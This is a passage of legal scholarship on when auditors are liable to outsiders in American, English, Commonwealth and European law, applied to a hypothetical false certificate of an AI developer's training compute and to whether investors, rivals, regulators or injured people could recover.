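The state's supreme court reversed the award by five votes to two. Lucas feared that the auditor would be the only solvent defendant after a bankruptcy and would have to pay for every bad investment. He also doubted that these investors, who hoped to profit quickly from a stock market listing, would have stayed away if they had known of the loss.

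Under *Bily*, only the client can sue merely because the audit was careless. An outsider within section 552 can sue for negligent misrepresentation, but it must identify a false statement in the report and prove that it was justified in relying on it. An auditor that commits deliberate fraud is liable to anyone it should have foreseen would rely on the report.

### When the law requires the certificate

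Section 552(3) sets a separate rule for people under a public duty to give information. They are liable to anyone in the class the duty is meant to protect, for losses in any transaction in which it is meant to protect them. The claimant does not have to belong to a limited group that the defendant had in mind. Typical defendants are public officials, such as clerks who certify copies of land records, but under the official commentary, the rule may also cover private persons whom the law requires to file information for the public's benefit.

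This rule does not apply to today's compute certificates, because no law requires them. If a future law required them, outsiders would have a better argument than under subsection (2), but would still face several obstacles.

If the law only required the developer to obtain a certificate, the duty might belong to the developer alone, and the auditor could argue that its only obligation was a contract it had chosen to sign. The engrossed text of Illinois's AI Act also places duties on the auditor, which "shall produce a report" signed by the lead auditor. A court could call that a public duty, although the report does not have to include a compute figure.

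The duty might also not be meant to protect investors. The Illinois General Assembly defines catastrophic risk in terms of death, serious injury and property damage, and provides that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. An investor would therefore struggle to show that legislators had investors in mind. Members of the public are much closer to the protected class, but their exposure to a dangerous model would not be a transaction.

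A court would also worry that if every compulsory audit created a public duty, subsection (3) would override most of the limits in subsection (2), because American law already requires public companies to have their accounts audited. In *Bily*, Lucas adopted the limits in subsection (2) but said the court was not necessarily endorsing the rest of section 552. Jasen declined to adopt the Restatement's test for New York at all. A legislature that wanted outsiders to be able to sue would do better to name them in the statute.

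### Four claimants

Suppose the auditor in the running example was honest but negligent, testing only the logs for the declared 100 days. The engagement letter names a regulator as a recipient of the certificate, and the developer publishes a summary. The table shows who could establish a duty of care, but not whether each claimant has a loss that a court would compensate.

| Claimant | New York | Section 552(2), including California | *Rosenblum*, if it still applies | Section 552(3), if a law required the certificate |
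|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Probably | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain |
| Investor | Only if the auditor knew of it and dealt with it | Yes, if the auditor knew the certificate was for that funding round | Yes, if the developer supplied the certificate | Only if the law was meant to protect investors |
| Rival developer | Rarely | Only if the certificate was meant for rivals | Only if the developer supplied it for a business purpose | Only if the law was meant to protect competitors |
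| Reader of the summary | No | No | Only for a business decision | Unlikely without a transaction |

The regulator has the strongest argument that the auditor owed it a duty under New York law. Jasen suggested that the accountant's agreement with its client could itself establish the link between accountant and claimant, for instance by promising the claimant a copy of the report. The regulator's claim under section 552 is less certain, because the section covers guidance for others "in their business transactions", and deciding whether a safety law applies is not obviously a business transaction. The auditor might argue that the regulator was exercising public power when it made that decision.

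Whether an investor can sue the auditor for negligence depends on what the developer told the auditor. If the developer said it needed the certificate to raise $500 million from a few funds, a court applying section 552 would probably let any of those funds sue. If the developer asked for a certificate for general use, the funds, like Ultramares, would have no negligence claim.

The rival's case depends on why it kept to the compute limit. If it did so only to obey the law, it probably did not rely on the auditor's certificate. It would have a better case if several developers had agreed on a limit and promised one another audited figures. In *White v. Guarente* (1977), New York's highest court let a limited partner sue an auditor because the partnership agreement required the audit and the 40 partners were a fixed group. Rivals that had signed a compute agreement would be in much the same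 position.

Someone who only reads the summary on the developer's website has no negligence claim under any of the tests. A company that relied on the summary when choosing the developer's model might have had one under *Rosenblum*, but courts have largely abandoned that approach. The Massachusetts opinion reprinted in *Economic Harm* calls it "generally disfavored". The opinion also distinguishes financial loss from bodily injury, for which ordinary tort principles can give outsiders wider rights.

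### The Illinois gap

An Illinois statute, *225 ILCS 450/30.1*, protects accountants from suits by most outsiders. A person or firm "licensed or authorized to practice under this Act" is liable to someone with whom it has no contract only if it committed fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or if it knew that a primary intent of its client was for the work to benefit or influence the particular person suing. The law professor Michael Polelle gives an example of the second case, in which a client tells its accountant that it needs an audit to get a loan from a specific lender.

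An accountant can narrow its exposure further by telling the client in writing who is intended to rely on the work and sending those people a copy. Then only those people and the client can sue it under the second exception. In the running example, a licensed firm could list only the regulator, send it the letter, and block careless-audit claims from every investor.

The state's AI Act does not require its auditors to hold an accounting licence, so a specialist AI firm without one would be outside the shield. A licensed accounting firm doing the same work could claim it, because the shield covers "professional services" generally. Two firms could make the same mistake in the same job logs and face different claims. (The shield is also due to expire on 1 January 2029, a year after the AI audits begin, unless the legislature renews it.)

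The unlicensed firm might still be better protected than this suggests. Illinois courts would rely on their own earlier decisions. In *Pelham v. Griesheimer* (1982), the state's supreme court held that a lawyer owes a duty to a non-client only if the main purpose of the work was to benefit or influence that person. A court could easily apply the same test to AI auditors. But it could also reason that an AI audit serves outsiders more directly than a lawyer's advice does, because its summary is published and state officials receive copies.

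A licensed firm may still be unable to use the statute to end a lawsuit at the start. In *Freeman, Freeman & Salzman, P.C. v. Lipper*, investors sued PwC after a revaluation of two funds cut some of their accounts by nearly half and others to zero. Two of the appeal judges held that the investors did not have to plead "primary intent", because the statute provides a defence that the accountant must raise.

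### Investors' claims under federal law

Federal securities law gives investors rights that do not depend on state tests of duty. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies when a company sells securities to the public under a registration statement, the disclosure document it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Buyers can sue over a material error in that document, and they can sue accountants, engineers and "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". A compute auditor could fit that description without being an accountant. But section 11 reaches the auditor only if it consented to being named in the registration statement as the person who certified the figure or a report used with the statement, so an auditor is not liable under that section if the developer merely used its certificate in the background.

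The claim is powerful because the investor does not have to prove negligence. The accountant must instead prove its own care, as Schreiber explains, by showing that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the figure. The auditor who never asked what the chips did after day 100 would struggle to show this, while one whom the developer deceived with relabelled logs might succeed. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers other documents filed with the Commission, but the investor must prove that it relied on the statement. The auditor also has a defence if it acted in good faith and did not know of the error.

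Many AI developers have raised most of their money privately, without a registration statement. Their investors would turn to Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in the purchase or sale of any security. Only people who bought or sold securities can sue under the rule, which excludes the rival and the ordinary reader of the summary.

Plaintiffs must prove more than negligence under this rule. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the president of a brokerage had stolen customers' money and hidden the theft by forbidding staff to open his mail. The customers argued that a careful auditor would have discovered this practice, but the Supreme Court held that they had to prove intent to deceive. It left open whether recklessness is enough, and federal appeals courts have since accepted that it is.

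The Court has also limited these claims to people who make false statements themselves. Since *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), private investors cannot sue someone who merely helped another person's fraud. An auditor makes the statements in its own signed certificate, so investors could still sue it over those. They could not sue it over the developer's compute report simply because it helped prepare the report.

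An auditor who signed despite the engineer's remark about reinforcement learning could be reckless enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5. But a 1995 statute requires investors to include in their complaint facts that strongly suggest the auditor was reckless, normally before they can demand the auditor's files. Without a whistleblower or the findings of an official investigation, investors might never learn what the engineer said.

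## Which outsiders may sue in England and the Commonwealth: Caparo and after

English judges share Cardozo's fear in *Ultramares* that one careless statement could make its author liable to everyone who reads it. They therefore usually let an outsider sue over a careless certificate only if the auditor knew that the outsider would rely on it for a particular purpose, and the outsider then did so and lost money. This is close to the American rule in section 552, but it comes from a different case, about a bank reference.

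### Assumed responsibility

Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was booking advertisements for a customer, Easipower, and would have to pay for them if Easipower did not. Through its own bank, it asked Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether Easipower was sound. Heller replied, free of charge, that Easipower was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements", but headed the letter "without responsibility on the part of this bank". Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost £17,000, according to the summary in Sapienza University of Rome's *Hedley Byrne Heller*.

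In 1963 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the agency's claim because of that heading. But the judges said that without the heading, the bank could have owed the agency a duty of care, even though the agency had no contract with the bank and had paid it nothing. In their view, a person who gives information knowing that someone will rely on it can take on responsibility for its accuracy. Lawyers call this an assumption of responsibility, though the speaker doesn't have to agree to be responsible. Lord Griffiths explained in a later case that the phrase describes the circumstances in which the law will treat the speaker as responsible.

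Lord Justice Denning had already described those circumstances in his dissent in *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951), which the Lords approved in *Hedley Byrne*. Accountants had shown a company's misleading accounts to a man they knew was thinking of investing in it, and he lost his money. Denning would have held the accountants liable for the man's first investment of £2,000, because they knew he needed the accounts for that decision, but not for another £200 he invested after two months with the company.

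### The takeover of Fidelity

The leading case on auditors is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Fidelity, a listed maker of electrical equipment, announced disappointing profits in May 1984. Its shares fell from 143p in March to 63p by the beginning of June. Caparo began buying them, and bought more after Fidelity sent out its audited accounts, which showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million. In October it completed a takeover at 125p a share. Caparo then sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence, alleging that the accounts should have shown a loss of more than £400,000.

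The judges assumed that the audit was careless and decided only whether the auditors owed Caparo a duty. The Court of Appeal had held that they did, because Caparo already owned some shares when it bought the rest, but the House of Lords unanimously disagreed.

Lord Bridge wrote that a duty of care exists only if the harm is foreseeable, the relationship between the parties is close enough (proximity), and it is fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Caparo had a good argument that its loss was foreseeable, because a company whose share price has more than halved is an obvious takeover target, and a bidder will read its accounts. New Zealand's Court of Appeal had let a bidder sue on similar facts in *Scott Group v McFarlane* (1978). Lord Bridge was willing to assume that a bid for Fidelity had been highly probable, but he preferred the dissent in the New Zealand case, where Justice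 Richmond said that an auditor must have had a specific use of its work in mind.

The Lords decided the case by asking why the Companies Act 1985 required an audit. They concluded that its purpose was to let shareholders, acting together at the annual meeting, judge the directors and if necessary remove them. If a careless audit hides a director's theft, the company can sue the auditor and recover the loss for all its shareholders. But helping people decide whether to buy shares was not a purpose of the audit, so when Caparo bought more shares it was in the same position as any member of the public.

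Lord Oliver admitted that people who had no vote at the meeting were also legally entitled to the accounts, and that anyone could read them on a public register. He still found it hard to believe that Parliament had investors in the market in mind.

Lord Bridge also objected that a wider duty would let anyone take the benefit of expertise that somebody else had paid for. This argument is weaker for compute certificates, which developers buy mainly to show to outsiders.

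Lord Oliver also drew four conditions from *Hedley Byrne*. An adviser will typically owe a duty if:

- it knows the purpose for which the advice is required;
- it knows that the advice will reach the claimant, individually or as one of an ascertainable class, for that purpose;
- it knows that the claimant is likely to act on the advice without making independent inquiries;
- the claimant does so and suffers a loss.

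A court can infer the adviser's knowledge from the circumstances, and a general description of the purpose is enough. An outsider in England therefore does not need the direct dealings with the auditor that New York courts usually require.

### Why Caparo is not a universal test

Courts had long searched for one formula to decide every duty of care, as Goudkamp and Nolan (2023) describe in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*. Many lawyers thought Lord Bridge had supplied it, and his three ingredients became known as the "Caparo test". The UK Supreme Court corrected that view in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a 76-year-old pedestrian in Huddersfield. The Court of Appeal had applied the three ingredients and decided that it would be unfair to impose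 a duty on the police.

Lord Reed held that this approach was wrong. Lord Bridge had himself described proximity and fairness as little more than "convenient labels". A court should first ask whether earlier decisions settle the matter. If they do not, it should reason by analogy from the nearest cases, and only then consider what is fair, just and reasonable. Robinson won on this basis because the law had long been settled that people must take care not to injure passers-by. *A novel development of tort law* (2019), a note on the case, objects that there is no principled reason against using a single test for both settled and new situations.

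The distinction affects which arguments a compute auditor could use. Lord Reed's examples of settled law include the rule that company auditors are not liable to people who are thinking of investing. An investor who relied on a certificate made for general use would be in a similar position, and could not avoid the rule by arguing that the result was unfair. Claims by a regulator or a party to an agreement on compute limits are less familiar, so a judge might have to consider fairness, and the auditor could point to the gap between its $2 million fee and the possible losses.

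### Purpose also limits the loss

An outsider who establishes a duty may still not recover every loss that follows from the false certificate. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the recoverable losses also depend on the duty's purpose. The claimant must prove that the loss came from the risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against.

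From 2006 the accountants Grant Thornton told the society, a small mortgage lender, that it could use a method called hedge accounting. The society had bought interest-rate swaps, contracts that protected it against higher borrowing costs, and the method kept changes in their value out of its accounts. In 2013 Grant Thornton realised that its advice was wrong. The society then had to restate its accounts, no longer had the capital that regulators required, and paid more than £32 million to get out of the swaps.

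The UK Supreme Court held Grant Thornton liable even though the firm had not advised the society to buy swaps. Its reason was that the society had wanted to know whether its business plan would work within the capital rules, and lost the money because the plan did not. The court also upheld a 50% reduction in damages for the society's own poor matching of swaps to mortgages. The New Law Journal's *Auditor sued for hedge accounting losses* (2021) put the sum owed at £13.4 million.

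*SAAMCO* (1996), a case about property valuers, illustrates the limit with a well-known example. A doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have avoided, and an avalanche injures him. The doctor is not liable, because the injury has nothing to do with the knee. For the same reason, an investor who bought shares in an AI developer because of a false compute certificate could not expect the auditor to pay for a fall in the share price caused by a competitor's release of a better model.

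Canada's highest court applied similar reasoning to two pieces of work by one auditor, Deloitte. Directors of Livent, a theatre company, had manipulated its books. In 1997 Deloitte found irregularities but still helped with a press release and a comfort letter, which gives investors' representatives some assurance about a company's figures before it sells securities. Deloitte then failed to expose the fraud in its audit for that year. After Livent collapsed, its receiver sued Deloitte on the company's behalf. According to the law firm Blakes, the trial judge awarded about C$85 million by taking the fall in Livent's value between the date when Deloitte should have resigned and the insolvency, then deducting 25% for ordinary trading losses.

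In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada cut the damages to C$40.4 million. All seven judges rejected the claim based on the comfort letter and press release, because Deloitte had done that work to help Livent attract investors and had not undertaken to help shareholders supervise the managers. The court allowed the claim based on the audit by four votes to three. A statutory audit is meant to help shareholders supervise managers, and the careless audit had kept a failing company alive while its debts grew, as the Law Times digest *Auditor liable for increase in liquidation deficit following audit which failed to* explains.

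Livent was the auditor's client, so the narrow purpose of an auditor's work can defeat a client's claim as well as an outsider's. If managers hid the cost of the 75 undeclared days from their own board and the AI developer later failed, its receiver would struggle to recover that loss from an auditor who certified compute only to satisfy a regulator.

### Disclaimers after Bannerman

In *Caparo* the Lords approved a decision that auditors owed no duty to a bank merely because it was lending to their client. But in the Scottish case *Royal Bank of Scotland plc v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002), the bank alleged that the auditors knew it would use the accounts to decide whether to keep lending. Lord Macfadyen held that such knowledge could be enough to create a duty, and that the bank did not have to show that the auditors had meant it to rely on the accounts. He added that they could have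 disclaimed responsibility to the bank but had not. As Mondaq's *Accountants' Liability Briefing* explains, he only refused to strike out the claim before trial and did not find the auditors liable.

Many British audit firms responded by adding what became known as a Bannerman clause, which denies responsibility to anyone except the client. *Technical Factsheet 84*, issued by the accountancy body ACCA, gives guidance on when such a clause is appropriate.

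A court upheld the clause in 2015. Barclays said it had lost about £45 million on loans to a hotel group after relying on two reports by Grant Thornton, according to Gowling WLG's *Court ruling is good news for auditors*. Grant Thornton expected the bank to see the reports, but on the first page of each it denied responsibility to anyone other than the company and its directors. Mr Justice Cooke dismissed the claim without a trial, saying that "sophisticated bankers can be expected to read documents put before them", as DAC Beachcroft reports. He also took into account that the bank had no engagement letter with the accountants and had paid them nothing, according to CMS's *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report*.

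A disclaimer can prevent a duty of care even when the outsider has dealt directly with the professional. In a Scottish case, a bank asked valuers for their report on a hotel and told them that its loan depended on the valuation. The valuers still owed the bank no duty because their disclaimer was clear, according to isurv's *Bank of Scotland v Messrs Fuller Peiser*.

Ordinary consumers have more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can disclaim liability for negligence only if the disclaimer is reasonable, and it can never disclaim liability for death or personal injury. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the Lords refused to enforce a surveyor's disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. She had paid for the survey through her mortgage lender, and surveyors knew that about 90% of buyers relied on such valuations. An investment fund or a rival AI developer looks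 much more like Barclays than like this buyer.

### Three engagement letters

Company law sets the purpose of a financial audit. No law requires a compute certificate, so its purpose would depend on the engagement letter and what else the auditor knew. Suppose again that the auditor carelessly tested only the logs for the declared 100 days.

A letter might name only the regulator and give the purpose as showing that the model is below the threshold. The regulator would meet most of Lord Oliver's conditions. The auditor's best answer would be that an agency with its own inspectors and the power to demand job logs was unlikely to act without making inquiries. Investors who later saw the certificate would normally have no claim, even if the auditor could have foreseen this. But the letter would not protect an auditor who knew that someone else would probably rely on the certificate. In *Caparo*,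 Lord Oliver took from *Smith* that an adviser's stated wish that nobody else should rely on its work cannot override such knowledge. If the auditor had seen a draft investor presentation quoting its certificate, a fund could cite *Bannerman* to argue that the auditor owed it a duty. To be safe, the auditor would also need a disclaimer on the certificate itself.

A letter could instead name the parties to a compute agreement. Suppose four developers agree to stay below 10^26 operations for a year and to exchange certificates. The auditor would know exactly who was going to rely on its work and why, so the other three developers would have a strong case that it owed them a duty. If one of them shelved a larger model because it believed the false certificate, it would lose revenue by keeping a promise that another developer had broken, which is the risk the certificates were meant to guard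 against. If it had also bought shares in the dishonest developer, it could not recover its loss on them, just as Caparo could not. It would be unclear whether the auditor owed a duty to a fifth developer that joined the agreement later, unless the letter covered future members.

If the letter doesn't state the certificate's purpose, a judge would look at the circumstances. An auditor that certified a total below 10^26 when a law applied above that figure could hardly deny knowing that a regulator might see the certificate. If the auditor also knew that the developer was raising $500 million, the judge might infer a second purpose. If it knew of no particular use, the certificate would be like Fidelity's accounts, and outsiders would probably have no claim. Leaving the purpose unstated is therefore risky for both sides, because the result could depend on what the auditor's emails show years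 later.

### Can an auditor write its own duty away?

The most serious objection to this body of law is that it lets auditors choose who can sue them. A careful firm will name only the regulator in its letter and disclaim responsibility to everyone else. The developer has little reason to object, because a narrow letter should cost less and the certificate will still impress people who do not read the disclaimer. Even a grossly careless auditor might then owe nothing to the investors it misled. Only a large fund could insist that the auditor accept responsibility to it in writing.

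A legislature can solve much of this problem by specifying the audit's purpose in the statute. In *SAAMCO*, Lord Hoffmann said that judges find the purpose of a statutory duty in the language and context of the statute. An auditor could not change that purpose in an engagement letter.

But *Caparo* also shows that requiring a certificate would not be enough to let outsiders sue. Parliament had required companies to have their accounts audited and to place them on a public register, and the Lords still read the audit's purpose as excluding investors. According to Mondaq's *Auditors and third party liability judicial reassurance*, the UK government later decided not to put the *Caparo* rule into legislation, so auditors and investors still depend on the judges' interpretation.

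In *Candler*, Denning pointed to a better model, the Companies Act 1948, which made professionals liable for negligent reports in a prospectus, the document that invites the public to buy shares. Parliament had specified both the people it was protecting and the transaction. A compute law could likewise list who may rely on a certificate and for which decisions, and void any disclaimer against those people. It would need a separate rule for people injured by a dangerous model, because most of them would never have read the certificate, and Lord Oliver's conditions protect only those who relied on it.

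## Who is harmed by a false compute certificate and which losses can be recovered

An outsider must prove that the false certificate caused a loss, even if the auditor owed them a duty of care. Investors and rivals would claim lost money, while the state would mostly have lost the chance to apply its rules. People injured by the model could have suffered far more, but they would have the most to prove.

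### Lost money

Suppose a fund buys $500 million of shares in the developer after reading the certificate for 6.9×10^25 operations. A year later a whistleblower reveals the other 75 days of training, a regulator opens a case, and the shares fall 20%. The fund has lost $100 million but can't simply claim that sum. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v Broudo* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that investors alleging securities fraud must show that the false statement caused their loss, and that paying an inflated price is not enough. If half of the fall had other causes, the fund could claim at most $50 million. The auditor could also argue that the developer used 75% more compute than it declared, so the fund may have bought into a better product than it expected.

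A developer that obeyed the rules might claim that it lost customers to a rival that saved time and money by evading the rules. *Anza v Ideal Steel Supply* (2006) suggests that American judges would reject this claim. Ideal alleged that a competitor undercut its prices by selling steel to cash customers without charging sales tax, and hid this by filing false tax returns. The Supreme Court rejected Ideal's main claim, under the federal racketeering statute, because the direct victim was the state of New York and Ideal could have lost sales for many other reasons. A developer that understates its compute also deceives the state and harms its rivals only through the market. A rival would have a more direct loss if it had kept to an agreed compute limit because it relied on the certificate.

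The state is the direct victim, but it may have little to claim beyond unpaid fees and the cost of an investigation. If the model causes an emergency, American courts generally don't let a government recover the cost of police and rescue services unless a statute allows it. In *City of Flagstaff* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a city that had evacuated residents after a railway accident.

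### From the certificate to an injury

Now suppose that a criminal uses the developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because surgeons cannot operate. To recover from the auditor, the family would have to prove that:

1. a careful auditor would have found the missing 75 days;
2. the regulator would then have learned the true total;
3. the regulator would have made the developer do something it had not done;
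4. this would have prevented the attack;
5. the criminal could not have done the same with another model.

The second step is not certain. Compute certificates are voluntary, so a developer could dismiss an auditor who objected and send the regulator its own figure.

The third step is probably the hardest. The Illinois Act does not make release depend on official approval, so the family would have to show what the developer's safety framework would have contained and why it would have stopped this criminal. If American laws let a regulator block any model above 10^26 operations until it had passed a review, the family could point to how the regulator had treated similar models.

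A claim over a false statement to a federal agency may fail before a court considers these questions. In *Buckman* (2001), patients said that bone screws had injured their spines. They sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer obtain clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, allegedly by misdescribing what the screws were for. They argued that the agency would not have cleared the screws without the false statements. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because the agency is responsible for policing fraud against itself. An auditor that certified a false figure to a federal AI regulator could raise the same defence.

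English courts are more flexible about what a third party would have done, at least where the loss is financial. Since *Allied Maples* (1995), a claimant who lost a 40% chance of a better deal can recover 40% of its value. But in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused damages to a man whose doctor's late diagnosis had cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. If judges applied that rule to regulators' decisions, a family that could show only a 40% chance of a different outcome would get nothing.

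The whole chain is also less certain than any single step. If each of the five steps is 80% likely and they are independent, the chain is only 33% likely. Courts rarely multiply the probabilities, and juries usually consider each element separately, which helps claimants.

### Why courts treat injuries more generously

Courts more readily find that an auditor owed a duty of care to people who were physically injured than to investors. Judges regard life and health as more important than wealth. When a fund overpays for shares, the seller gains, but no one gains from an injury. A large investor can also protect itself by contract, but a hospital patient has no dealings with the developer and so cannot.

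Judges also worry less about the unlimited claims that troubled Cardozo in *Ultramares*, because a falling wall can hurt only the people near it. This reason is weaker for AI because one model could contribute to injuries in many countries. Even so, two English cases about inspectors show how much the kind of harm can matter.

### The ship surveyor and the aircraft inspector

In February 1986 the cargo ship *Nicholas H* developed cracks in its hull. The owners called in a surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), a classification society, which checks ships against its own standards. An owner can hardly insure or charter out a ship without such a society's approval. The surveyor recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo. The owners objected, and he let the ship sail with temporary repairs. It sank a week later with more than $6 million of cargo. The shipowners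 paid about $500,000, the legal limit for a ship of that size, and the cargo owners sued NKK for the rest.

In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that NKK's surveyor had been careless but held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty. Lord Steyn said that the surveyor had only failed to stop a danger for which the shipowners were primarily responsible, whereas a surveyor who dropped a lighted cigarette into a combustible cargo would cause the loss directly. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who could insure against any shortfall, and a claim against NKK would upset that balance. Steyn also feared that NKK, a non-profit body carrying out 14,500 surveys a year, might become defensive and might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

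Lord Lloyd dissented. He saw an ordinary case of careless work that destroyed property, and noted that nobody had produced evidence of the cost of insurance. He was sceptical of NKK's suggestion that it might not survive such claims. A compute auditor could borrow Lord Steyn's point that somebody else created the danger, but the auditor works for profit, and no treaty divides the losses from AI.

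In *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), a passenger was injured when a kit-built aircraft crashed. An inspector had approved the aircraft although its gearbox and propeller did not match, and a flying association had issued the certificate it needed to fly. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the association both owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse said that *Marc Rich* had no relevance to personal injury, and that it would be remarkable if a passenger had no claim in such a case.

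Verbruggen (2022), in *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*, argues that the inspector's control over the danger also mattered. The aircraft could not legally have taken off without his approval. A compute auditor has no such control today and may be closer to the defendant in *Sutradhar* (2006). In that case, a British research council had tested well water in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic, and did not mention the omission in its report. A man who had drunk contaminated water sued, and the Lords held that the council owed him no duty of care because it had no control over the water supply. A compute auditor could likewise say that it counted operations and never tested whether the model was dangerous. If a future law required a safety review before the release of any model above the threshold, a certificate that a model fell below it would be much more like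 the aircraft's permit to fly.

### American rules on physical harm

In the United States, many courts follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who provides a service to a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. If that person is careless, an outsider who suffers physical harm as a result can recover if at least one of these conditions is met:

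- the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- the defendant had taken on a duty that the client owed to the outsider;
- the harm resulted from the client's or the outsider's reliance on the service.

The auditor would first argue that counting operations protects no one. If a court disagreed, the family's best argument would be that the false certificate increased the risk. Inspectors usually reply that failing to notice a danger does not increase it, but a false certificate might have kept the regulator from opening an investigation. The family would probably fail on the second condition unless the auditor had taken on one of the developer's safety duties. It would also fail on reliance, because the developer knew the truth and the patient had never heard of the auditor.

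Section 311 of the same Restatement may fit better, because the regulator did rely on the certificate. Under that section, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third persons they should expect to be endangered if the recipient acts on it. California's supreme court applied this rule in *Randi W.* (1997). School officials had written glowing references for a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a pupil said he assaulted her. The court let her sue the officials even though only the hiring school had relied on the references. The family could argue that the regulator is like the deceived school and the patient is like the pupil, but they would still have to prove the five steps.

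American courts have also accepted claims against food safety auditors. Verbruggen describes a listeria outbreak from melons that killed 33 people after the auditing firm PrimusLabs had certified the farm. Several state courts agreed that PrimusLabs owed the victims a duty of care, but the firm settled before any trial on whether it had been careless.

### The breast implant certifier

The fullest record of claims against a technical certifier concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, had certified PIP's quality system, a certification PIP needed to put the European CE mark on its implants. TÜV inspected PIP 13 times without reporting a breach of the rules. French authorities discovered the substitution in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. About 30,000 women in France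 had the implants, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim, partly because they thought TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on that point in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), but it left the conditions for liability to national law, as its press release, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), explains. It also held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or read business records, but must act if evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs.

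French courts took longer and reached the opposite result. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision, and France's highest court ordered a rehearing in 2018. In a separate group of cases, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) describes how TÜV could have caught the fraud. For several years, PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. An auditor who compared the two figures would have noticed the shortfall, and surprise visits would then have exposed the industrial silicone. Comparing chip-hours would expose the missing 75 days in much the same way.

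The Aix court accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional awards of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in all. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model. Victims of an AI system might have even more trouble proving which model was involved.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the liability of TÜV and its French subcontractor, whose auditors had played down the problems they found and grown too close to PIP. It held that women outside the EU could also claim, because people there trust the CE mark too. It overturned the part of the Paris judgment that made TÜV liable only from September 2006, because PIP's gel purchases had been suspiciously low before then and zero in 2004. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) found that an appeal court was wrong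 to date the effects of TÜV's failings from April 2001, because PIP's fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that certifiers can be liable for failing to make such inspections.

### The dam and the factory building

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in 2018. Prosecutors allege that its engineers knew the safety margin was too low but signed to avoid losing business from Vale, the mine's owner. TÜV SÜD denies liability.

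In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD, and charged both TÜV SÜD and Vale with environmental crimes. The case later moved to the federal courts, which scheduled evidence hearings from February 2026 to May 2027. A judge can decide whether to send the homicide charges to a jury only after those hearings. A civil court in Munich, where TÜV SÜD has its headquarters, first heard claims from Brazil in September 2021 but had not ruled on liability by late 2025. Vale agreed in 2021 to pay about $7 billion to settle claims by the state of Minas Gerais. The causal chain is shorter than for a compute certificate, because the engineers certified the safety of the structure that collapsed.

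In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Injured workers and bereaved families sued the Canadian retailer Loblaws, which bought clothes from a factory in the building, and Bureau Veritas, which had inspected the factory for Loblaws in 2011 and 2012. In *Das v George Weston* (2018), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the claim, mainly because the plaintiffs had sued too late under Bangladeshi law.

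As Verbruggen explains, the courts also found that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty. Loblaws had hired it to check workplace health and safety, not the building's structure, and had replaced it months before the collapse. But Bureau Veritas accepted that it would owe a duty to workers injured by its careless inspection of something its contract covered. A compute auditor could rely on similar limits of scope and time. If its certificate covered only the first 100 days of training, or the model as it stood on a certain date, it would deny responsibility for anything the developer did later.

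### Should certifiers pay for injuries?

Verbruggen thinks auditors should have to pay if they were careless and had some control over the danger. This liability gives them a reason to be careful. A large firm that is liable for its subcontractors will choose and supervise them more carefully, and victims can recover from it when a small subcontractor has no money. Better audits also help public inspectors who lack staff or expertise, as most AI regulators probably will.

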